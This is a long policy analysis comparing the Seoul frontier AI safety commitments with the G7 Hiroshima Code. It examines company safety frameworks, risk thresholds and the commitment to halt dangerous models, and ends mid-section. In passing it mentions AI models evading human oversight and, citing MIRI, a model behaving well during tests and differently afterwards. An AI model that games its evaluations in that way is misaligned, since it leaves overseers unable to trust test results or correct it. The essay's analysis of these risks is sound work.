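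The results varied widely between commitments. Every company reported on its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. The score for watermarking and similar measures was 92 per cent, but half of the companies met that commitment by default because they made no audio or image models. The average for outside reporting of vulnerabilities was 34 per cent. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on the security of model weights, where the Seoul list repeats the American heading word for word. The eleven include Meta, IBM, Cohere, Inflection and Nvidia, all of which also signed in Seoul.

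A zero here means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights, and they had not promised to publish the details. The scores also cannot show what the companies would have done without signing. The ten companies that have signed both texts average about 63 per cent and the other six average well under 40, but the ten include the largest developers, which have more staff to document their practices.

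Even so, the study gives little reason to think that signing leads companies to put these phrases into practice reliably. Two of the researchers scored each company independently, and their first judgements differed in about a quarter of cases, often because the commitments were vague. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them, and allow the public to check compliance. The Seoul list of best practices is less precise than the American one because it has only the headings, without the explanations. Although the list is the part of the Seoul text that most resembles the Code, the companies made no general promise to report on it, since commitment VII covers only how they implement commitments I to VI.

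## The duty to publish a safety framework

Action 5 is the closest of the Hiroshima Code's eleven actions to the promise that opens the Seoul text, because under both a company writes down how it manages risk and lets outsiders read the result. Under Action 5, organisations should "develop, implement and disclose AI governance and risk management policies". The Seoul signatories promised to publish, before the summit in France, "a safety framework focused on severe risks".

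In Action 5, the G7 asked organisations for policies that address "the range of risks associated with AI systems", make clear who is accountable, and apply throughout a system's life "where feasible". It also asked them to update these policies regularly, train their staff in them and, where appropriate, disclose privacy policies for personal data, users' prompts and the system's outputs. The G7 did not ask for all this in one document or set a deadline.

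A large company could probably meet Action 5 with what it already has on its website, such as a statement of AI principles, a privacy policy, a description of its review board and a technical report on each model. Someone could read all of these and still not learn what the company would do with a model that could help build a biological weapon. Action 5 already covered disclosing a risk management policy, and the Seoul signatories added a promise to address that kind of question in a single document by a set date.

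IBM and Samsung responded to the Seoul commitments with documents that would satisfy much of Action 5 of the Hiroshima Code. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, which runs on a phone or other product instead of in a data centre. METR leaves both out of its list of published frameworks and notes that IBM's summary is not a framework for managing severe risks.

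The companies were less exact about what the framework has to contain. Their opening promise states only the framework's subject. But commitment VIII, as AGORA reproduces it, refers to the framework "as described under I-VI", which suggests that the framework should cover everything from risk assessment to the division of responsibilities inside the company.

### What a framework contains

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a convenient example because its thresholds are fairly concrete. METR quoted the second version at length in a December 2025 review. OpenAI tracks three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. For each, it writes a threat model that describes how a model's abilities could lead to a particular severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group has to approve the threat model. OpenAI then sets two capability thresholds, High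 and Critical.

In biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to the right equipment, it can produce a biological threat from start to finish without human help. OpenAI measures the help to novices against the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline keeps the standard steady, whereas comparing each model with the one before might make every step look small.

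Suppose testers find that a new model could guide a biology student through making a known pathogen. The model has reached the High threshold, so OpenAI has to protect it against theft during development and may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If the model reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI would also need safeguards against the harm itself during development, even if it never planned to release the model.

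This is recognisably the procedure in commitments I to IV. A lot still depends on what "sufficiently" means and who decides. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, graded nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

METR found nine elements that recur across the companies' frameworks. Besides thresholds and safeguards, they include a timetable for testing, tests designed to draw out a model's full capabilities, and a procedure for updating the policy. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all nine.

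Cohere's framework looks rather different, dealing mainly with risks to the company's business customers. It covers malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination. This matches the concerns its chief executive raised when the company signed, but only loosely fits the Seoul commitment to publish a framework "focused on severe risks". METR still includes it in its total of twelve published frameworks, so that total is generous.

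### Who published, and when

Ten of the twenty signatories appear to have had a framework by the deadline of 10 February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had theirs before the Seoul summit. Magic published its framework in 2024, as did Naver, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the deadline. The file name of Amazon's framework, linked in METR's March 2025 review, suggests that the company finished it on 9 February.

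Two more companies were late. xAI had only a draft, and the copy that METR linked is dated 20 February. Nvidia had published by March, but it is not among the publishers in an older version of METR's list, which already includes xAI's draft. Nvidia had signed only on 7 February, so a delay of a few weeks is excusable.

The number then stopped rising. METR counted twelve frameworks in both March and December 2025, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives the same figure for May.

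The table shows where all twenty signatories stand, with the date of the latest evidence for each.

| Signatories | First framework | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Before the Seoul summit | Updated, June 2026 |
| Magic, Naver | 2024 | Published, December 2025 |
| Meta | February 2025, on time | Updated, June 2026 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft | February 2025, on time | Published, December 2025 |
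| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | Updated, June 2026 |
| Nvidia | By March 2025, late | Published, December 2025 |
| IBM, Samsung | None on severe risks from frontier AI | Unchanged, December 2025 |
| Mistral AI | None | No full framework, June 2026 |
| Zhipu.ai, MiniMax, 01.ai | None | None, June 2026 |
| Inflection AI, Technology Innovation Institute | None | None, December 2025 |

In December 2025, METR's list of published frameworks included none of the last eight companies in the table. Zhang and colleagues also counted eight signatories that had failed to keep the promise, and found no framework from any of the three Chinese signatories. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, advised Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to publish a full framework.

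Some of the eight may have a defence, since a company with no frontier models arguably doesn't have to publish a framework. Samsung, IBM and perhaps Inflection might argue this. Zhipu would find it much harder to do so, because its models had reportedly caught up with the best American ones by June 2026. MiniMax and 01.ai signed three days before the deadline and could hardly have met it, but more than a year later they had still not published a framework.

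When Mistral came last in the institute's index, it told AFP that the index's framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to the AFP report carried by eNCA, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify. The Seoul text has no exception for such models, and a company arguably needs a plan for them more than for others, since it cannot take a model back once people have copied it.

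The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, applied a stricter test, checking the sixteen original signatories against every component of what they had promised. Nine days after the deadline, it reported that ten had fallen short, including Meta, even though Meta had published a framework on time. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

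### Did Seoul make a difference?

The duty to publish could be seen as government endorsement of an existing practice, and the dates partly support this view. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Published company policies* dates the first version of Anthropic's framework to September that year, eight months before Seoul and a month before the Hiroshima Code. OpenAI followed later that year, and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024, four days before the companies signed the Seoul commitments.

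The UK government openly acknowledged that some developers might already have safety frameworks. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, its announcement at the end of the summit, it said that leading developers would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, describes the commitments as "drawing inspiration" from the three companies' frameworks.

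Google's example is weaker than the other two because Google published its framework only four days before the summit. The text of the commitments must have been more or less settled by then, and Google may well have published with the summit in mind. Anthropic and OpenAI clearly published their frameworks without needing the Seoul commitments.

Nine other companies published frameworks after the summit, but not all nine can be credited to the Seoul commitments. Magic published its policy in 2024 and did not sign until February 2025. Nvidia published within weeks of signing, and may have felt able to sign because its framework was nearly ready. The remaining seven are Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

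Six of those seven published their frameworks in February 2025, nine months after they had signed and within days of the deadline. The deadline probably explains this timing, since the European and Californian rules on frameworks were not final until later in the year. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had published safety policies in response to a looser request from the British Technology Secretary in October 2023, but they did not publish frameworks until the Seoul deadline.

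The deadline may have affected when companies published their safety frameworks without being the reason they published them. The companies that signed were also presumably the ones most willing to write a framework, and nobody knows what they would have done without the commitments.

A rough comparison of Chinese developers does not suggest that signing the Seoul commitments leads to publishing a framework. Zhipu signed and Alibaba did not, yet neither has published one. The Future of Life Institute gave both a D- for safety frameworks and attributed the ratings largely to Chinese regulation. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit that never signed, did release a framework in July 2025, together with Concordia AI, a social enterprise. Zhang and colleagues describe its "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and its "red lines", which can lead to limits on a model's development or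 release. Its creators meant it as a template for developers to adopt.

The contents of the later frameworks also suggest that the practice spread from the first few companies. In March 2025 METR checked the nine later frameworks for the nine elements of the three early ones. Eight included protection of model weights, six had capability thresholds, and only four covered drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests. The later companies had adopted the format but often left out some of the more demanding parts.

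The Seoul commitments probably caused some of these frameworks to exist, and almost certainly caused several to appear when they did. The case is strongest for companies such as Cohere and G42, which had not been among those publishing policies in 2023. The lack of new frameworks after the deadline also suggests that the deadline mattered. Companies that missed it suffered little more than bad publicity, and none of those still without a framework in March 2025 had published one by December, so METR's count did not rise.

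In any case, the sceptic's objection is a poor reason to treat the Seoul commitments as a restatement of the Hiroshima Code. The Seoul commitments codified a practice that came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and METR. One example of that practice already existed when the G7 leaders issued their Code, but the leaders did not ask other companies to follow it.

### How the twelve frameworks score

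The most detailed assessment of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. Its 2025 paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues), scores all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each score comes with quotations from the framework, an explanation and a suggestion for improvement.

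Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a framework would get if it matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion. The peer ceiling is 54 per cent, so a company with the median score could triple it by copying its competitors. The gap is widest in governance, where the peer ceiling is 75 per cent and the median is 20. In risk analysis and evaluation the figures are 39 and 17, so even a company that matched the best examples would still score low.

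Stelling and colleagues suggest that one reason for the large gap in governance may be that companies can borrow the necessary arrangements from other industries. Few companies have done so. Only Anthropic described something like a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most also scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet listed. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most kept considerable discretion over decisions such as whether to pause.

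These percentages do not measure how far the companies kept their Seoul promises. In commitment VI, the signatories agreed only to review their internal governance and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. They never promised to appoint a risk officer or bring in auditors, so a company could fulfil the commitment and still score badly. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since the industries they used as a benchmark have had decades of practice.

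The benchmark is also partly SaferAI's own. The researchers derived their criteria from a risk management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study. SaferAI had contributed to G42's framework too, so in that case it was partly assessing its own work.

More importantly, Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. They also acknowledge that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts ranked the companies in a broadly similar order in 2026, with Anthropic first for safety frameworks at B-, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. But the institute assessed frameworks under the same four headings, so its results are not a fully independent check.

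Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks, without a clear justification. The Seoul signatories had reserved the right to change their approach, but they had also promised to disclose any changes and explain them. Without a record of what changed and why, an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or merely lowered its standards. Such records matter more as revisions become more frequent. Anthropic, for example, issued version 3.0 of its framework in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by November.

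## Thresholds for intolerable risk

The Hiroshima Code refers to risks that are too high, but gives developers no way to tell when a model has reached that level. In the preamble, the G7 called it "not acceptable" to develop or deploy AI in ways that pose "substantial risks". Under Action 1, developers should test and mitigate with the aim that their systems "do not pose unreasonable risks". The G7 defined neither term.

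Suppose two developers each find that a new model gives a chemistry graduate some useful advice on making a nerve agent. One releases its model because it considers the risk reasonable given the filters it has added, while the other considers the risk unreasonable and withholds its model. Both can claim to have followed the Code, and no outsider could show that either was wrong. A developer can also put off deciding what "unreasonable" means until it has the test results and knows what a delay would cost.

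In commitment II, the Seoul signatories promised to settle that question beforehand.

### The parts of commitment II

In the text that AGORA reproduces, the first two of Commitment II's five sentences use "will", and the other three use the weaker "should". Companies "will" set thresholds and assess whether a model has breached them, which includes monitoring how close it is to a breach. The thresholds "should" reflect input from trusted actors and fit the international agreements that the companies' home governments have joined. Companies "should" also explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations.

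How close a model is to a threshold matters because a company that notices a breach only afterwards already has a dangerous model on its servers. For example, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that after several days of tests on Astra, an unreleased model, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. Given the right tools, Astra could find new security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended systems, without a human directing each step.

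The first announcement came while the question was still open, when a warning is most useful. But OpenAI made both judgements itself. In late July it had disbanded the team that assessed its most serious risks and divided the work among other teams, according to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian report relaying Financial Times coverage.

Other methods track more gradually how close a model is to a threshold. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested models in seven areas of risk against its yellow and red lines. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025), Pistillo proposed breaking each dangerous capability into the smaller skills a model must acquire first, so that testers could see how many it already had. He wanted standards bodies to list these skills so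 that every company would measure the same things.

The companies promise to take outside input, but they decide whom to trust and include home governments only "as appropriate". They also promise to align their thresholds with international agreements, which constrains them more on some risks than on others. A day after the companies signed, ministers named several agreements in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), including the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. A threshold that tolerated real help with a nerve agent would be hard to reconcile with those conventions. The ministers named no agreement on models that evade human oversight, so companies have little to align with on that risk.

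The definitions at the end of the Seoul text include another requirement: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The signatories did not specify who should be able to do this. A company's staff can work with a vague threshold because they know what they meant by it, but outsiders need wording that different readers will understand in the same way. The signatories left out a stricter test from the British government's paper of October 2023. In a passage that Pistillo quotes, the government recommended thresholds on which "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree".

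### Capabilities, outcomes and probabilities

The Seoul Commitments let each company decide what form its thresholds take, and that decision largely determines what an outsider can check.

| Threshold stated as | On a ferry | What an outsider needs in order to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A capability | Waves above three metres | Test results, and an agreed way to read them |
| A harmful outcome | Capsizing with passengers aboard | A judgement on whether the model could bring it about |
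| Probability times severity | More than 0.001 expected deaths per crossing | An estimate of how likely each accident is, and how many it would kill |

The third row comes closest to what people mean by risk. If one crossing in 100,000 ends in an accident that kills 200 people, each crossing carries 0.002 expected deaths, twice the limit. But this measure doesn't distinguish a one-in-ten chance of ten deaths from a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths, since both come to one expected death. A company might reasonably want a stricter limit for the second.

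Most AI companies use capability thresholds, which are the easiest form to apply. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body, also considers them a better guide to danger than the computing power used in training. In December 2025, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published frameworks, all except those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. Another eight signatories had no framework, so eleven of the twenty had no capability thresholds in a published framework.

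OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is among the few that include a number. A model reaches the Critical level if it can work as a superhuman research scientist, or if it can produce a "generational" improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The second criterion is met only if the company can sustain that pace for several months. If such a step took ten months in 2024, the threshold would be a new generation every two months.

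OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes its thresholds as ones "we can measure". *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critical essay, disputes this because OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months", and has no scale for comparing one release with the next. It also objects that OpenAI certifies the result itself. According to the essay, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The essay recommends a halt once an independent body finds that models can complete, half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person two months.

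The objection about measurement is strong, because an outsider can see when OpenAI releases its models but not how much of any speed-up came from AI and how much from extra staff or chips. The faster pace also has to last for months, so OpenAI could confirm a breach of this half of the threshold only after months of the development the threshold is supposed to warn about. The wording comes from the second version of the framework (April 2025), and OpenAI was still using the framework to judge models in September 2026.

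Meta defines its thresholds by harmful outcomes. In the framework that METR quoted in December 2025, one outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. Another is an attack on a large company's well-protected network that is automated from start to finish. For each outcome, Meta describes "threat scenarios" that might lead to it, and a model reaches the critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios.

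These outcomes are easy to understand, and they supply the specific examples that commitment II mentions. But to tell whether a model has reached the threshold, an outsider has to judge what an attacker could do with it and whether the attacker could do the same without it. Meta's testers have to make the same judgment, but they have the test results.

xAI put figures on the harm. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the version of 20 August, the misuse it wants to prevent is an attack with weapons of mass destruction, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, that causes "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages". This looks like the third form in the table but has only half of it, because xAI gives no probability. A one-in-ten chance of such an attack and a one-in-a-billion chance are very different risks, and the figures do not separate them. An outsider can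 compare the figures with the number of dead after an attack, which is too late.

xAI has reissued the document at least twice. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), of December, still promises "quantitative thresholds" and extends to catastrophic risk as Californian law defines it. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), of 30 June, refers to "significance and severity thresholds" for deciding which new kinds of risk to include.

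The August version also had two thresholds that outsiders could check quite easily. xAI would deploy a system only if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on the MASK test and answered fewer than one in twenty requests on restricted subjects. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the danger of an AI system turning against its developers.

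Because xAI had set a numerical threshold, a critic could point out when the company departed from it. When xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, it argued that the MASK results were not a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant. The critic noted that the threshold had no exception for coding models.

Thresholds that describe the danger well can therefore be harder to check than those that describe it poorly. OpenAI's and Meta's thresholds are more closely tied to the harms that matter, while xAI's test scores better fit the signatories' promise to assess whether a threshold has been breached.

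### How much risk companies say they will accept

A capability threshold should rest on a risk tolerance, Stelling and colleagues' term for the most risk a company is willing to accept. In their study for SaferAI, they looked for risk tolerances in the twelve frameworks.

No company reached 25 per cent. Meta came closest with 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13, and almost all the others scored below 10. The companies did better at describing unacceptable harm in words. Meta scored 75 per cent for its list of outcomes, and eight of the twelve companies scored at least 25. Google DeepMind scored only 10 per cent because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms.

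No company stated its tolerance as probability times severity. Nvidia multiplies likelihood by severity and by how easily people can observe the hazard, but it uses the result to score risks, not to set a limit. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but Stelling and colleagues found it unclear what probability of such harm the company would accept.

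OpenAI's figures are also far higher than xAI's. An attack that killed 500 people would be five times xAI's figure but might not count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. Both companies signed the same promise about severe risks, yet the damage they have in mind differs by a factor of a hundred or more. The comparison is rough because the two definitions serve somewhat different purposes.

These results do not show that any signatory broke commitment II, because none promised to express risk as a probability. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that the methods for doing so may not exist yet, and there are no recorded AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a rate.

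The findings on outside input are more damaging, because the signatories agreed that they should seek it. Almost every company scored zero for documenting outside guidance on its risk tolerance. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 10 per cent, for referring to "relevant high-quality research" and to information from industry forums. No company documented a process for setting its tolerance. Some may have consulted their governments without publishing this, but the obvious place to mention it would have been the explanation of how they chose their thresholds.

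### What a self-chosen threshold is worth

A company that writes its own threshold can set it so high that no model will reach it for years, or word it so loosely that the company never has to admit a breach. Pistillo, who collected criticisms of the early frameworks, gives the example of "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase from the first version of OpenAI's framework. If 30 per cent of novices in a trial completed a laboratory procedure with a model's help and 20 per cent completed it with a search engine, readers would disagree about whether the improvement was meaningful, and the company would have the final word.

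The company can also change a threshold when its models approach or cross it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI presented the rewrite as part of an effort to tighten its safety practices, and it may well be. The Seoul commitments would not have prevented OpenAI from loosening its framework, provided that it explained the change publicly.

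Stelling and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that an explicit limit lets outsiders see when a company weakens it. Google DeepMind, for instance, has changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.0 of its framework compared progress with the rates of 2020 to 2024 and gave a doubling as an example. Version 3.0 replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Anyone who compares the two versions can see that the company removed the number.

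Journalists can also track changes to a company's thresholds. In April 2025, the day after OpenAI updated its framework, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" and had now given itself more discretion. Some safety experts still welcomed the new version.

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework, published in August, omitted the draft's capability thresholds.

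The thresholds did not constrain xAI, though there is no evidence that it removed them because of Grok 4. METR (2025) had included the draft in March among the twelve published policies. Having received credit for the draft, xAI cannot easily dismiss it as non-binding as soon as a model fails to meet it.

The reply also holds, but its claim is modest. Outsiders noticed the change because the draft was public. Stelling and colleagues compared the two versions and found other places where the final version was weaker. For example, "would" became "may", and a commitment to have external teams test the safeguards was gone. None of these changes came with a clear justification. A week after AI Lab Watch criticised the final version, it had heard nothing from xAI.

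A published threshold is therefore more useful as evidence against a company than as a restraint on it. How much that evidence matters depends on whether customers, investors or governments listen to the critics who cite it. The Hiroshima Code would have given critics even less to cite. If xAI had promised only to avoid "unreasonable risks", no test result for Grok 4 could have contradicted the promise, and xAI would have had no reason to edit it.

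### The governments' promise of shared thresholds

Thresholds common to all companies would answer much of the objection, because no company would be choosing its own. Governments took up this idea in Seoul on 22 May 2024, when 27 countries and the EU agreed, in the UK government's description, "to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI development and deployment". Michelle Donelan, the British Technology Secretary, said that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work together on defining where risks become severe.

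The ministers' wording was more cautious. They said they "plan to collaborate" on thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. They listed factors for judging a model's risk, including its capabilities, its safeguards, how it might be misused and how many people it reaches, but gave no levels for any of them. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* noted that the statement lacked specificity. China took part in the discussions but did not sign the statement.

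By late 2026 there was no sign of an agreed threshold, and later rules leave the choice to developers. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, companies define "appropriate" and measurable risk tiers. California's law requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use. If the EU and the other governments had agreed on common levels, the EU's code would have been a natural place for them.

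The most concrete recent proposal came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who in November 2026 suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower figures meaning better prediction. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), he put GPT-4 at about 0.91 on a logarithmic scale and reported that a model at about 0.76 had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. Developers would commit not to go below an agreed figure until they had better ways to understand and monitor what their models do.

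Pachocki acknowledged that developers test on different data, and that a model that reasons step by step can become more capable without its perplexity falling. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which outsiders do not have. No other developer had publicly agreed to the idea when he published it.

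## The commitment not to develop or deploy

The Hiroshima Code already prohibits building or releasing some AI, but this is easy to miss because the G7 put it in the preamble, before the eleven actions. It says organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI "in ways that" help terrorists or criminals, undermine democratic values, do particular harm to some people or communities, or create substantial risks to safety, security or human rights.

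The idea that a developer should sometimes not develop or deploy a model therefore predates the Seoul commitments. On its face, the G7's prohibition is also broader than the Seoul promise to halt. Suppose a signatory's model produces convincing false news so cheaply that it distorts an election. The company has broken its Seoul promise only if it had set a threshold for that kind of harm, and few companies have. Under the Code, it should not have released the model in that way, whatever its thresholds.

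The Code's prohibition gives a developer very little to act on. The G7 did not define "substantial", and the words "in ways that" let a developer whose model could help terrorists answer that it will release the model differently, for instance with a filter. Organisations that report to the OECD describe how they apply the Code's eleven actions, which do not include the prohibition.

Commitment IV of the Seoul text deals with the same subject. Its novelty lies in the form of the rule.

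### From a breach to a halt

Commitment IV, as AGORA reproduces it, has three sentences, and each goes further than the one before:

1. The companies set out the processes they intend to follow if a model's risks "meet or exceed" a threshold.
2. Those processes include developing and deploying the model further only if the company assesses that the residual risk "would stay below" the threshold.
3. "In the extreme", the companies commit not to develop or deploy the model at all, if they cannot apply mitigations that keep the risk below the threshold.

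Unlike steps 1 and 2, which concern what a company writes, step 3 is a promise about what it does. It is also the only place in the eight numbered commitments where the signatories used "commit" as a verb.

The Seoul commitments do not specify what counts as being unable to apply a mitigation. It could mean that nobody has invented one, or that the existing one would take a year to apply and the company would lose its lead. This ambiguity has limited effect. In either case, a company that follows step 2 has to wait, because the residual risk is not below the threshold until the mitigation is in place.

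The Seoul commitments do not define "develop" or "deploy". METR explains that stopping deployment and stopping development guard against different dangers. Stopping deployment keeps a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it. Stopping development matters when thieves could steal the model from the company's servers, or when a danger such as a model deceiving its developers can only be found and corrected during training. A company usually learns what a model can do after at least partly training it, so a promise not to develop the model "at all" will mostly mean ending training early or not starting on a successor.

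The commitment is harder to apply to a model already in use. If users discover a way around the model's filter six months after release, the company should presumably not "further" deploy the model, but the signatories did not promise to withdraw it.

### Reactions in 2024

In the UK Government's press release, Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed the companies' commitments to halt models that present extreme risks "until they can make them safe". He evidently understood the halt as a pause that ends when the mitigations are good enough.

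Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, considered it vital to get international agreement on the "red lines" beyond which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous without adequate mitigation. She was excited that many parties had agreed "to set out such red lines". Her wording is accurate because the companies agreed that each would draw lines, but did not agree where to draw them. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, called for thresholds that work together across companies and countries.

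Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments helped lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. A spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

Jamie Moles, a technical manager at the cybersecurity company ExtraHop, was less impressed. In Infosecurity Magazine, he called the commitments "a classic case of empty promises" and complained of vague principles such as "secure, trustworthy, ethical". Of those words, only "trustworthy" appears in the Seoul text, and the complaint would fit the Hiroshima Code better, because Commitment IV is fairly specific about what a company should do. Moles was more justified in asking for clear restrictions to which businesses "can be held accountable", because the signatories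 did not name anyone who could hold them to their promise.

### The rule as a formula

A short formula makes it easier to see who decides what. Let T be the threshold, M the set of mitigations available to the company, alone or in combination, and R(m) the estimated risk that remains after the company applies mitigation m. The rule is then:

*Proceed only if some m in M gives R(m) < T, and apply it.*

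Under the Seoul commitments, a company agrees not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation can bring its risk below the threshold. This applies even when the risk is exactly at the threshold, because a risk that "meets" the threshold counts as a breach.

The company supplies every term. It sets T, which the law firm Freshfields describes as the level "deemed by it" to be intolerable. It estimates R, since step 2 depends on the company's own assessment. It also decides which mitigations belong in M. For example, a company could count limiting a release to fifty vetted customers as a mitigation. That would lower the risk, but it would also let almost any model pass in some form.

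Critics of safety frameworks have attacked the term R more than any other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* considers the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI better than nothing, but too vague and not cautious enough, and argues that a framework cannot meaningfully bind a company until methods of evaluating risk improve. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from MIRI, a research institute that regards human extinction as a real possibility, adds that AI developers face a difficulty that engineers in older industries, such as bridge building, do not, because an advanced AI model might interfere with its own inspection by behaving well during tests and differently afterwards.

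Suppose a company has trained a model that could help an extremist spread a dangerous pathogen. Its framework sets T at a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe per year. Its testers estimate that without safeguards the chance would be 1 in 1,000.

| Reduction from safeguards | Residual risk per year | Under commitment IV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | Stop |
| 80 per cent | 1 in 5,000 | Stop |
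| 90 per cent | 1 in 10,000 | Stop, since the risk meets the threshold |
| 95 per cent | 1 in 20,000 | Proceed |

Suppose the company can achieve only an 80 per cent reduction but wants to release the model anyway. It could raise T to 1 in 4,000. It could run new tests and conclude that the risk without safeguards was only 1 in 2,500, which an 80 per cent reduction brings down to 1 in 12,500. Or it could add account monitoring to M, on the assumption that this will stop 60 per cent of the attempts that get past the filter, which also leaves a risk of 1 in 12,500.

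Any of these changes could be made in good faith. New tests, for example, sometimes show that an earlier estimate was too high. An outsider would notice the change to T most easily, because thresholds are in the published framework, while details of tests and safeguards may be withheld under commitment VII's exceptions for sensitive information.

The company could also underestimate the risk in good faith. If the risk without safeguards is really 3 in 1,000, a 95 per cent reduction leaves a risk of about 1 in 6,700, and the company releases a model that it had promised to withhold.

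No company has published a threshold in this numerical form, so in practice the comparison between R and T is a judgement expressed in words. The logic is the same, but it is harder to notice if the company has changed R or T.

### The same model under the Hiroshima Code

Under the Code, the company has no threshold and must decide whether the risk is "substantial". If the catastrophe would kill a million people, a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 means 200 expected deaths a year, and a chance of 1 in 20,000 means 50.

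A cautious developer could call both risks substantial and withhold the model even with the better safeguards, although commitment IV would let it proceed. A less cautious developer could call neither risk substantial, because the catastrophe will almost certainly not happen in any given year, and release the model with the weaker safeguards.

The G7's prohibition can therefore be stricter or more lenient than the Seoul rule, depending on who applies it. Once a company has defined its terms, the Seoul rule has only one outcome, which makes it more predictable but not necessarily safer. A company that sets its threshold, T, very high could release models that most people would find alarming and still comply.

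### When a competitor's model is already out

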